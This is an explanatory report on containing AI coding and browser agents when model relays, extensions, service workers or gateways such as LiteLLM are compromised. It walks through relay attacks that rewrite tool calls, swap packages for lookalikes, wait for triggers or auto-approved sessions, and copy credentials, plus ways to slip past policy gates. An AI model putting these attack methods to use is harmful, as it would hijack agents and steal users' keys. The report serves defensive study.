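# Containing AI agents when a model provider, relay, browser extension or service worker is compromised

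## The parts of an agent system and the authority each is given

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task for someone, such as editing files, running commands, filling in web forms or sending messages. The model only takes in text and returns text. A separate program on the user's side, the agent runtime, sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model responds with tool calls, which are structured messages that each name one tool and its arguments, such as "run this command" or "click this button". The runtime carries out the call and sends the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is complete.

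Users write hardly any of an agent system themselves. The model provider is the company that runs the model. Requests and responses between the runtime and the provider often pass through a relay, which papers also call a router, gateway or proxy. An agent that works inside a web browser shares it with extensions and with background scripts that websites have installed. Each part needs some authority to do its job, and most can do much more than their jobs require. A component is compromised when it acts beyond what the user agreed to, whether its owner is malicious or an outsider has taken it over.

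### A coding agent fixes a build

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build, the example request that *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses to illustrate what a relay can see. The runtime collects the error log and some source files, adds its tool definitions, and sends everything to the address the developer has configured, which belongs to a relay. The relay checks the developer's key, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. The model returns a tool call, such as a command that installs a missing package. The relay passes the call back to the runtime and records how many tokens (the units of text providers charge for) the exchange used. The runtime then runs the command.

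The developer wanted the runtime to read the project, run the build and edit some files. But the command runs on her machine under her user account, so it has the same authority she does, as Xie and colleagues point out. It could also read the access keys in her home directory or delete a different project. In an auto-approved session, tool calls run without asking the user, so nobody checks the command first.

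The user has agreed to let the provider read the request and answer it, and the answer can contain any tool call. Most research on relays sets aside the risk that the provider will misuse this authority. Xie and colleagues assume an honest provider, and *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes providers that tamper with their own models. This is a reasonable way to isolate the relay problem, but a defence designed on that assumption does not reduce the provider's authority.

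People use relays mostly to save money and for convenience. Relays offer cheaper tokens, a way around regional restrictions, and one key in place of several. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large relay service, and found 25 interactive agents or front ends where a custom address would make sense. Of those, 23 (92%, though the paper's abstract says "roughly 88%") accept the user's own credentials or a custom address. This figure counts products that permit the arrangement, not people who use it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) gives a figure closer to actual use: 1.25 million pulls, or downloads, of New API, an open-source template for running a relay.

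### Two encrypted connections

The relay can read the developer's traffic even though it travels over TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections. TLS protects a connection between two endpoints, and the developer has made the relay one of them. Her runtime opens an encrypted connection to the relay, using the key the relay issued to her. The relay decrypts the request, reads the parts it needs, and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider, using the provider's key. The response returns through the same two connections. Between them, the relay holds the prompt, the source files, any passwords in them and every tool call in its memory as plain text.

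Luo and colleagues note that an ordinary network eavesdropper would have to break the cipher, forge a certificate or hijack a network route to get the access that a relay's operator has. The operator needs to do none of these because the user's own configuration sends traffic to the relay. Stronger encryption on the connections to and from the relay would not reduce the operator's access.

A relay must read the fields that tell it where to send a request, so the message from runtime to provider can't be encrypted in full. A workable design has to leave some fields readable and protect the rest. Current agents don't do this. Luo and colleagues argue that users let a relay read the traffic but never agree to let it alter what the agent executes, yet nothing in the arrangement separates the two permissions. When the runtime receives a well-formed tool call, it runs it without being able to check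 whether the model produced that call or the relay substituted another.

Choosing an honest relay matters. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured malicious relays, and Luo and colleagues cite it as evidence that attackers already exploit the relay's position. But Luo and colleagues also insist that even a fully compliant relay has this weakness, and they seem right. An honest operator can lose control of a server, and the developer's runtime would not detect the change.

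### A browser agent files an expense claim

The second agent works in a browser. An employee asks it to find a hotel receipt in his webmail and file an expense claim on his company's site. In this example, the agent is itself a browser extension, which is a common design. Explaining what it can reach requires four terms from browser security.

An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, and browsers use it to separate sites. The webmail and the expense site have different hosts, so they have different origins, and a script from one normally cannot read the other's pages or stored data.

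A content script is extension code that runs inside a web page and can read and change it. The agent's content script reads the receipt, types the amount into the form and presses the submit button. The browser runs it on whichever sites the extension has permission for, and many extensions request permission for every site. Several extensions can have content scripts in the same page at once. They all work on the same document, which doesn't record which script made each change.

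The extension service worker is the extension's background script. It has no page of its own, and it can use the privileged browser functions on the extension's permission list, such as opening tabs, reading cookies and sending requests to other sites. In this design it acts as the runtime: it sends page text to the model provider, receives tool calls and sends commands to the content script.

A page service worker is different from an extension's service worker, despite the similar name. A website installs it, and it can answer the network requests that the site's pages make, such as by returning a stored copy when the user is offline. It can run even after the tab that installed it closes, because the browser restarts it when the site needs it. It controls only pages from its own origin, but it can serve any contents for those pages, including the employee's expense form.

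The agent is useful because it can move data between sites that the browser keeps separate, such as the employee's webmail and the expense site. He installed it to carry a receipt from one to the other, and it acts on both sites with his logins. Encryption is no more help here than at the relay, because the browser has already decrypted the page by the time a content script reads it. Other extensions in the same browser are also a practical danger, because extensions have taken over browser agents before.

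The table collects both requests. Its middle column gives what the user needs from each part for the task at hand.

| Component | What the user granted | What it can technically do |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime of the coding agent | Read the project, run the build, edit files to fix it | Anything the developer's account can do: run any command, install any package, read keys and other projects |
| Relay | Read requests in order to forward them, choose a provider account, count usage | Read and copy every prompt, file and credential in the traffic; rewrite any response, tool calls included |
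| Model provider (both agents) | Read the request and answer it | Keep the request; return any tool call, which an auto-approved session runs unseen |
| Content script of the browser agent | Read one receipt, fill in one form | Read and change every page on every site where the extension has permission |
| Extension service worker of the browser agent | Send the relevant page text to the model, carry out the tool calls for the claim | Use every browser function on its permission list, on any permitted site, with the user's logins |
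| Another extension, such as a spelling checker | Check spelling | Read and change the pages it has permission for, including text the agent reads and buttons it presses |
| Page service worker of the expense site | Make the site faster and usable offline | Answer its pages' requests with any content, after the tab has closed and reopened; nothing on other origins |

The difference between the last two columns is what an attacker gains by taking over a part, and what a defence has to shrink.

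The middle column involves some judgement, because people rarely spell out what they are agreeing to. When the employee clicks "allow" on the spelling checker's request to read and change data on all websites, he could be said to have granted exactly that. Counting it that way would remove the gap from the table without making his receipts any safer. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what users approve and what an add-on actually does. They study skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads on demand, and describe a demonstration in which a skill that was supposed to make GIF images downloaded and ran ransomware. The user had approved the skill once, which allowed it to read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts.

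The same paper rates browser extensions as less risky than other kinds of add-on because they run in a sandbox, get moderate vetting, and have no autonomy. But a browser agent that ships as an extension does have some autonomy. The sandbox still protects the employee's computer, but it does little to protect his mail and expense account, which are already accessible inside the browser.

### Reading, changing and doing more than was granted

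A user lets a relay decrypt her requests so that it can forward them. The relay can exceed that authority by reading, changing or doing more than she granted. It reads more if it searches the traffic for passwords, changes more if it swaps the package name in an install command, and does more if it sends the provider requests she never made and charges them to her account with the relay. A browser extension can exceed its authority in similar ways, by copying the receipt, altering the amount in the form or submitting a second claim.

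A defence against one way of exceeding authority often does nothing about another. Reading a request leaves no trace in the response, so a runtime will miss it even if it carefully inspects every tool call. Xie and colleagues make this point about checks on the user's side, which can examine only what the relay delivers, after the secrets have left in the request. Luo and colleagues concentrate on changes to responses, and they say that guaranteeing unaltered responses does not address passive reading. One kind of excess can also enable another, since someone who copies a key from the traffic can use it a month later from another machine, without the relay.

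### Compromised components and prompt injection

Much of the discussion of agent security concerns a different attack, prompt injection, in which the attacker controls only data that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or the text of a receipt. The attacker plants instructions in that data and hopes that the model will follow them. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes two rules of thumb that practitioners use against it. The researcher Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" in agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" builds on this warning by allowing an agent two of these properties without human approval, and all three only with a person in the loop.

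The budget allows the coding agent to run unattended if it reads only the company's own code, because it then has only two of the counted capabilities, access to private data and the ability to communicate. A hostile relay can still take the agent over by writing the tool call itself after the model has finished. The relay doesn't need to feed the model poisoned text or influence its output, so training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this attack. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* finds the same weakness in two common safeguards, lists of permitted commands and a second model that reviews responses, because both assume the response is the one the provider produced.

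Both attacks exploit a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it by a party without that authority. The relay cannot run commands on the developer's laptop, but the runtime can. When the runtime executes a tool call that the relay has altered, the relay is using the developer's authority, even if the runtime's own code has no faults. Prompt injection exploits the same runtime through the model.

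The standard vocabulary for compromised components comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses. More than 100 industry experts contributed to its Top 10 for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025), whose fourth entry, ASI04, is "agentic supply chain vulnerabilities". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in the announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that systems in which agents connect to tools and to other agents as they run have shown how easily attackers can poison runtime components. Cox (2026), in *Attacking & Threat Modeling The Agentic Top Ten*, quotes the list's fuller definition, under which the vulnerabilities arise when agents, tools or related artefacts provided by third parties may be "malicious, compromised, or tampered with in transit". The last phrase covers a hostile relay, and browser extensions fit the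 accompanying list of components, which includes plug-ins and update channels.

OWASP's category, ASI04, is wider than the one used here. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate it with an exploit of GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The malicious instructions reached the agent as text in a public issue, and the server worked as intended. By the distinction above, that is prompt injection, and replacing the server with one known to be trustworthy would not have stopped it.

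### Three means of containment

Containment means enforcing limits on a component from outside it, so that they hold even when the component is hostile. Promises in a relay's terms of service and instructions telling the model to behave don't count.

Permissions set in advance what a component may request. For the coding agent, they usually take the form of a policy gate, a fixed check that allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. A gate fails closed if it blocks whatever it cannot approve. Isolation keeps data and functions out of a component's reach. The developer can run the build in a container that holds no access keys, and the employee can file his claims from a browser profile with no other extensions. Verification of origin lets the receiver check who produced a message. For example, a provider could sign its tool calls, and a relay could prove with a hardware-signed statement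 which code it is running.

OWASP's advice covers all three. According to an SC Media report on the list, OWASP recommends strict allowlists, sandboxed execution, signed manifests and cryptographic attestation of identity, along with inventories of components and "kill switches" that revoke a compromised tool. An inventory does not by itself contain a compromise, and a kill switch works only after someone has noticed the problem.

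Allowlists, attestation and isolation each have a weakness. Xie and colleagues describe a relay that replaces a package with a malicious one of nearly the same name. An allowlist that checks only the download site doesn't block this. They also caution that attestation proves which code is running, but that the code may still be bad. Isolation is limited by the access the task requires, because a build agent can't fix the build without access to the source.

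Cox is much more pessimistic about the whole programme. She criticises a paper by the AI company Anthropic that recommends tool allowlists, limited permissions and human review, arguing that such measures are either impossible at scale or, if applied strictly enough to be secure, would remove the autonomy that makes an agent an agent. This seems too strong as a general verdict, because signing a tool call doesn't restrict what the model can request. But she has a point about permissions. The employee's agent must be able to submit an expense claim, and a rule that lets it submit the correct amount will also let it submit a false one unless the rule also checks the amount against the receipt.

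## The measurement of 428 model relays

A relay can alter the commands that a coding agent runs. To estimate how often this happens, Liu and colleagues ran a coding agent through 28 paid relays and 400 free ones for *Your Agent Is Mine*, published in April 2026, which they describe as the first systematic study of the problem. Nine of the 428 relays, or 2.1%, inserted malicious code into the tool calls they returned.

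The 2.1% figure comes from a particular market. The paid relays came from Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from Shopify shops, while the free ones came from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post whose author rewrote it in October from the paper's full text, most of the sample comes from Chinese-language markets and communities, and two open-source templates, sub2api and New API, dominate the free relays. Liu and colleagues left out enterprise and invitation-only services and didn't test well-known services such as OpenRouter.

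*The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, calls this a convenience sample from the part of the market most likely to cause trouble. That is fair, but many people buy there. The commentary mentions Taobao sellers with more than 30,000 repeat purchases. The 2.1% figure is more useful to someone who buys cheap tokens from an anonymous seller than to a company that has a contract with a named supplier, which can learn little from it.

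### Two attacks and two refinements

Liu and colleagues divide attacks by a hostile relay into two classes. In payload injection, the relay changes a tool call after the model has produced it. In secret exfiltration, the relay leaves the traffic unchanged but copies secrets from it, such as access keys, system prompts or environment variables (settings that often include passwords).

The study's other two categories are refinements of payload injection. In dependency-targeted injection, the attacker replaces a package with a malicious one that has a similar name, which gets past a check on web domains. The attacker must publish the malicious package in advance, and it can stay in the developer's local cache after she stops using the relay.

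In conditional delivery, the relay forwards everything unchanged until some condition holds, then starts to alter calls. The paper lists five kinds of condition: the tool in use, keywords in the content, signs of what sort of user is connected, the time, and the number of requests so far. A customer who tests a relay with ten requests won't detect tampering that starts after 50.

### How the researchers tested each relay

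*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a four-stage test. The researchers first registered an account with the relay and obtained a key. They then connected a coding agent through the relay and gave it randomly selected tasks, some their own and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a collection of command-line exercises. These tasks lead an agent to run commands, install packages and change files, so a relay that injects code had realistic opportunities to do so.

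In the third stage, the researchers ran every returned tool call in a sandbox, which recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A separate analysis agent then reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as benign rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious. The "benign" label is necessary because relays also rewrite responses for innocent reasons, such as to convert one provider's message format into another's. What a call does when it runs is therefore much better evidence of an attack than a difference in its text.

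A relay counted as injecting only if it had rewritten a tool call "into an attacker-controlled command or dependency". Accidentally garbling a command or secretly substituting a cheaper model would not count.

Copying leaves no mark on the response, so it needs another kind of test. The researchers sent canary credentials through the relays. These are planted keys with no legitimate use, so any use of them reveals a leak. The canaries were keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the private key of a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The researchers counted an AWS key as touched if it produced activity on AWS after crossing a relay. This test would miss a relay operator who copied a key and kept it for later.

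### What the relays did

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the paper's results separately for paid and free relays.

| Observed behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a canary AWS key after it crossed the relay | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted wallet after its key crossed the relay | 0 | 1 |

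One of the two relays with a trigger began altering calls only after the first 50 requests. The other acted only in sessions that seemed to be auto-approved, and only if the project used Rust or Go. Targeting auto-approved sessions lets an operator avoid the users most likely to read a command before it runs. The emptied wallet held less than $50.

The paid sample is too small to show whether paid relays are safer than free ones. The paid rate of 3.6%, against 2.0% for free relays, comes from one relay in 28, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%. None of the 28 paid relays leaked an AWS key, but if paid relays leaked keys exactly as often as free ones, a sample of that size would still show no leak about 30% of the time. Liu and colleagues similarly say that paying for access makes the service more stable but doesn't prove that the tool calls are intact.

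AWS keys sent through 17 of the relays were later used, but that doesn't show who took them. Relays often form chains. In the paper's example, a developer buys access from a Taobao reseller, who buys from a larger aggregator, who sends requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to the company hosting the model. All four can read everything, though the developer chose only the first. *The Cost of Proxies* points out that any hop in such a chain could have leaked the key, and that an automated credential scanner could have produced the same signal. The same doubt applies to the wallet. The figure of 17 is therefore probably not a count of dishonest operators. But someone else ended up using a key sent through each of these relays, which is what matters to a customer.

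The counts may also overlap, since one relay can both inject code and leak keys. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports that 18 relays abused credentials, apparently by adding the relay in the wallet case to 17 others. That total is correct only if the wallet case involved none of those 17.

Nine may be too low a count, even for this market. The researchers could observe each relay only from outside and for a limited number of requests. They acknowledge that a relay may have had triggers that their tasks never set off, which no test of fixed length can rule out. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) found no confirmed injection in 3,332 responses from 20 relays, but it warns against pooling the two studies' rates, since its harmless one-off requests may not provoke attacks that depend on an agent's tools or credentials.

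### A leaked key and decoy relays

A relay operator who doesn't intend to attack anyone can still expose customers if the relay depends on a key or another relay that someone else controls. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments on this.

In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where relay operators gather. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens from GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at least one session contained several different credentials. A customer whose requests run on a leaked key is exposed to the stranger who controls that key.

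The researchers couldn't always trace the leaked key. A relay operator might have used it to serve customers, an unrelated person might have used it directly, or it might have entered a longer chain. The experiment shows that a leaked key can end up being used for agent sessions, but not how many of those sessions came through relays.

The second experiment used decoy relays with known weaknesses or weak passwords, spread over 20 web domains and 20 IP addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses. Some of this was the scanning that any exposed server attracts. More unusually, people then began to use the decoys as links in working relay chains. About 2 billion tokens passed through them, with some 13 gigabytes of readable prompts and responses.

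That traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and it exposed 99 different credentials. Whoever controlled the relay could have altered a shell command in every session. In 401 sessions (91%), commands were auto-approved, which users call "YOLO mode", so an altered command could have run without anyone seeing it first. An attacker in the researchers' position would not have needed a trigger or a lookalike package. The researchers kept only aggregate data and salted hashes, which let them count items without storing them.

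These sessions belonged to other people, who had no practical way to know that their traffic had reached a decoy. A developer can investigate the relay whose address she types into her settings, but she can't see where that relay sends her request next.

The two experiments in *The Cost of Proxies* show that someone will use a leaked key or a weak upstream relay set out as bait. The paper goes too far in saying that they measure the probability that a normal relay gets drawn in this way. Measuring that would require sampling normal relays and counting those that came to depend on such a key or relay. The 91% is similarly limited because it describes sessions that reached a few badly secured relays, and people who route their work through the cheapest available chain may well be less cautious than other Codex users.

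### From an altered call to an executed one

The researchers also built a relay called Mine, which can carry out all four kinds of attack. They connected it to four agent runtimes: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. For each kind of attack, they sent 1,000 requests through each runtime. None of the runtimes checked whether the relay had altered a response. The altered call arrived in a valid form in 100% of plain payload injections and 99.6% of package swaps.

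These are delivery rates. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* quotes the paper's warning that they are "compatibility measurements, not end-to-end execution rates". A valid tool call can still fail to run, because the runtime may ask the user for permission first or a sandbox may block it. So the 100% shows that the message format does not block the relay, and the harm depends on what the runtime does next.

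Donghao Fu and colleagues measured that next step in July 2026, in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* They wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted them, one per run, while an agent worked on three real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of coding problems. Each configuration took 1,200 runs. They replayed recorded model responses instead of generating new ones, so that any difference came from the relay. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and the one built into the code editor Cursor.

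None of the four agents blocked any malicious calls, whether the relay replaced the whole response or regenerated the surrounding explanation to suit the malicious command. The result was the same in the more cautious settings the researchers tried. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to limit the agent to reading, but it relies on an instruction to the model, and the malicious call comes from the relay. Some agents can have a second model review risky actions, but the review request goes through the same relay, so a hostile operator can tamper with the verdict too.

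Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which the user approves actions one by one, because human decisions would have affected the results. They therefore did not measure how often a developer would spot the altered command and refuse it. The other limits, only three tasks and a single run of each combination, matter less because repetition would hardly change a result of zero in every configuration.

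A developer who judges the agent by its work might not notice anything either. The injection lowered the task completion rate by 0.91 to 7.28 percentage points, depending on the model. In most cases the agent handled the bug as well as it would have without the injection, but it also ran the attacker's command.

### What a policy gate can catch

Liu and colleagues tested three controls that users can install without the provider's help. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the figures below from the full text. The figures come from synthetic data that the researchers' own scripts generated, so they don't show how well the controls would work against relays in the field.

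| Control | Payload injection caught | Swapped packages caught | Conditional delivery caught | Harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Records only | Records only | Records only | None |

The policy gate checks each shell command before it runs and blocks downloads from domains, and installs of packages, that are not on its allowlists. In the test, it stopped all 500 injected commands and all 500 swapped packages. It also blocked ten of 1,000 harmless commands, all installers from mirror sites missing from the domain list. At that rate, a long session with 200 harmless commands would be interrupted about twice, which most developers could tolerate. The lack of a figure for conditional delivery matters little, because the gate applies the same check to every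 call, so a relay gains nothing by waiting unless it also changes what it sends.

The researchers then considered an attacker who knows about the gate and either puts the malicious file on a permitted domain or arranges for a harmless-looking command to run a script already on the machine. In a simple test of such evasion, the gate let through every sample, because it checks where a command gets its material but cannot detect what the material does. Adding mirror sites to the list would reduce false alarms but also give this attacker more places to put malicious files. Liu and colleagues still rate the gate the strongest control that users can deploy immediately, but call it only "a coarse but useful filter for obvious high-risk workflows".

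The result depends on the package list. One part of the paper describes a gate that checks only domains, but the gate in the experiment also checks packages. Without the package list, the gate would pass a swapped package from the usual registry, and the 100% in the table's third column would presumably fall to about zero.

Fu and colleagues tested a similar pair of lists, which stopped only 30.8% to 44.1% of the malicious calls, depending on how the relay had disguised them. The main reason for the much lower rate seems to be the choice of attacks. Liu and colleagues tested the gate on downloads and installations, which it checks. Of the 400 calls Fu and colleagues wrote, 123 create or edit files, for example to plant a bug in the code, and a list of domains and packages does little to stop those. The perfect score in the first study therefore shows that the gate applies its rule correctly,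 but Fu and colleagues' results give a better idea of how much the rule leaves out.

The lists also blocked harmless calls more often in the second study. When the relay replaced whole responses, the lists blocked 419 malicious calls and 231 harmless ones, so 35.5% of the blocked calls were harmless. This isn't comparable with the 1.0% in the table, which is a share of all harmless commands. Fu and colleagues also tried a second model as a reviewer, reached directly at the provider's address so that the relay couldn't interfere. It stopped between 39.1% and 64.4% of the malicious calls, depending on the reviewer and the disguise, and never examined edits to existing files.

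A gate can also fail because of how the user installs it. Claude Code lets users attach a check that runs before every tool call. If the check crashes or takes too long, Claude Code continues with its normal permission process, so in an auto-approved session the call runs. A mistyped path in the settings file disables the check without warning. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* recommends writing the check so that it explicitly refuses whatever it can't parse, and confirming on the first call that the check has run.

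### Screening and logging

Anomaly screening is meant to catch altered tool calls without fixed lists. It scores each call on features available to the runtime, such as risky shell patterns and how random the characters in the arguments look. WisPaper's *[Security Alert] Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives isolation forests as an example. These statistical models identify unusual items by how few random cuts it takes to separate them from the rest.

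The screening works fairly well on crude injections and badly on swapped packages. A command that downloads and runs an unknown script looks odd, but an install command with a slightly different package name looks like any other, and the screening has no copy of the original to compare it with. Waiting for a trigger doesn't change how a call looks, so the 50.9% for conditional delivery probably reflects the kinds of call in that test set.

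If a relay altered one call in every 1,000, screening would raise about 67 false alarms for each altered call and catch at most 89% of the altered calls. A developer who had switched off permission prompts to save time would soon ignore such warnings. Tightening the threshold to allow only 1% false alarms doesn't solve the problem, because screening then catches only 43.5% of plain injections and almost no swapped packages. Liu and colleagues suggest using screening to decide which calls a person should review first.

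The gate and the screening can only check how a call looks, because neither has access to what the model produced. Liu and colleagues conclude that only a signature from the provider would prove that a call matches the model's output, and that no major provider offers one.

The transparency log is append-only and doesn't evaluate the traffic it records. Each entry stores the request and response, the relay's address, details of the encrypted connection and a hash of the raw response. An entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so ten thousand calls would take up less than 13 megabytes. Users can't tell from the log whether a relay has altered a response, because the log records the response as it arrived. They also can't tell whether someone has copied a key.

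The log is useful once a developer learns from another source that her relay was hostile. She can then look up which sessions went through the relay, which commands ran and which credentials were in the traffic, and replace those credentials. She has to keep the log where the relay can't reach it, and remove the secrets themselves from the stored requests so that they can't be stolen from the log.

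## The LiteLLM gateway: a poisoned package and exposed provider keys

A company that doesn't trust anonymous relay sellers can run its own relay. LiteLLM, an open-source project from BerriAI, is a popular choice. It comes as a Python library and as a relay, called the gateway, that translates requests into each provider's format. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, and the project disclosed several flaws, two of which could expose the provider keys held by an honestly run gateway.

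### Why the gateway holds so many keys

Suppose a company runs LiteLLM for 200 engineers and has accounts with three model providers. It stores the provider keys in the gateway's settings or database and gives each engineer a separate gateway key. The company can then set a budget for each engineer, or revoke an engineer's access, without changing anything at the providers.

Keeping the provider keys on the gateway is safer than copying them onto 200 laptops, but it puts them all in one place, where the gateway must be able to read them at any moment. The security firm Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), says that an attacker who compromises a package in this position can take secrets "without needing to directly breach upstream systems". The company has authorized the gateway to spend money only on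 its engineers' requests, but someone with a copied key could spend it on other requests.

### The malicious packages of March 2026

On March 24, attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that version 1.82.7 was uploaded at 10:39 UTC with malicious code in the gateway's server file. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI. This version added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malicious code ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

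The code searched the machine for SSH keys (used to log in to servers), cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings files where developers often keep provider keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, which doesn't belong to the project. If it found credentials for a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together, it read every secret in the cluster and tried to install a backdoor on each machine. FutureSearch doesn't report any altered tool calls, but malicious code inside a gateway has the same access as the hostile relays in the 428-relay study, so it could have altered them.

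A bug in the malware led to its discovery. At FutureSearch, a Cursor add-on had pulled in LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. The startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the file again, and the processes multiplied until the machine crashed. An engineer there then traced the cause with help from Claude Code.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the index and its download count fits the longer period. It recorded over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, whereas all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 68,000 in 40 minutes.

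PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version instead of a specific one. The number of victims is harder to determine because one build server can download the same package many times. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Customers who ran the gateway from the project's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and its dependencies, were not affected because the image used specific versions of those dependencies.

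### How the attackers gained publishing access

The malicious versions appeared under LiteLLM's own name on PyPI, the public package index, where adding a version requires the project's publishing credentials. PyPI attributes the upload to an exposed API token, a kind of publishing password. Datadog Security Labs also describes a compromise of the real project, not a fake or lookalike package. Some accounts attribute the attack to dependency confusion, but that doesn't fit this evidence. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a package under the same name as a company's private one, and the installer fetches the public copy by mistake.

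The attackers got the token through Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua. Aqua had disclosed an earlier breach on March 1 and had replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. Aqua says the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials. On March 19 the criminal group TeamPCP published a malicious Trivy release. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on a component that runs Trivy in automated builds, so even a project that requested a specific version by its label could have received malicious code.

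LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in the system that built and published its releases. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three contributing factors: all build steps shared one environment, the publishing credentials were permanently stored in it, and the build did not pin Trivy to a specific version. Trivy needed to read LiteLLM's code, but it could also read the publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, call this their current understanding. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reaches the same conclusion. FutureSearch found no matching release on the project's GitHub page, which is consistent with someone uploading the files directly with a stolen token.

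### A signed malicious release in October

After March, the project replaced its permanent PyPI token with short-lived credentials and began signing its Docker images. These changes did not prevent a second compromise. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that on October 21 the project's own release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The release stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes and in the Docker registries for about two and a half hours.

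A user who checked the signature would have found it valid, because it showed only that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the release. The security firm Socket found that the build records named a source repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by a hyphen. This time Docker users were at risk too, because labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious build. Socket also found code intended to steal credentials stored in a gateway's database.

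LiteLLM initially reported that the attacker took engineers' GitHub tokens from the logs of one of the company's gateways, which was reachable from the internet. It later warned that some of its early updates were inaccurate or incomplete, so this account of the first break-in is uncertain.

### An SQL injection in the key check

The first of the two flaws, CVE-2026-42208, let an attacker read a gateway's database without planting any code. The gateway checks each request by looking up the caller's key in its database. In versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, one such lookup inserted the key into the text of the query instead of passing it as a separate value, so an attacker could send a specially written "key" that changed the query (SQL injection). The attacker didn't need a valid key, because the flaw was in the code that checks keys. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) says that an attacker could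 read the database and perhaps modify it, gaining access to the credentials the gateway manages.

Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, say more cautiously that the impact depends on the gateway's configuration, network exposure, database permissions and stored data. An operator who kept provider keys out of the database, for example, would have had less to lose. The security firm Sysdig, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), reported exploitation within 36 hours, before anyone had published a working example. The attackers used the exact names of the database tables, which anyone can look up in LiteLLM's open-source code. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on May 8.

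In March, LiteLLM had told users to install version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later verified release. Version 1.82.6 contained no malware, but it did contain the SQL injection flaw, as did 1.83.0, the first new release after the attack. LiteLLM did not fix the flaw until 1.83.7, so anyone who followed the March advice and stayed on either version had a vulnerable gateway.

### Sending provider keys to an address the user chooses

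The second flaw, CVE-2026-84377, became public on September 2. Exploiting it required a valid gateway key, which every engineer in the example company has. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), anyone with a key could redirect a provider call to an address of their choice, and the gateway would send its stored provider credentials there. This makes the gateway a confused deputy, since an engineer who isn't allowed to read the provider key can make the gateway deliver it. Versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 fix the flaw.

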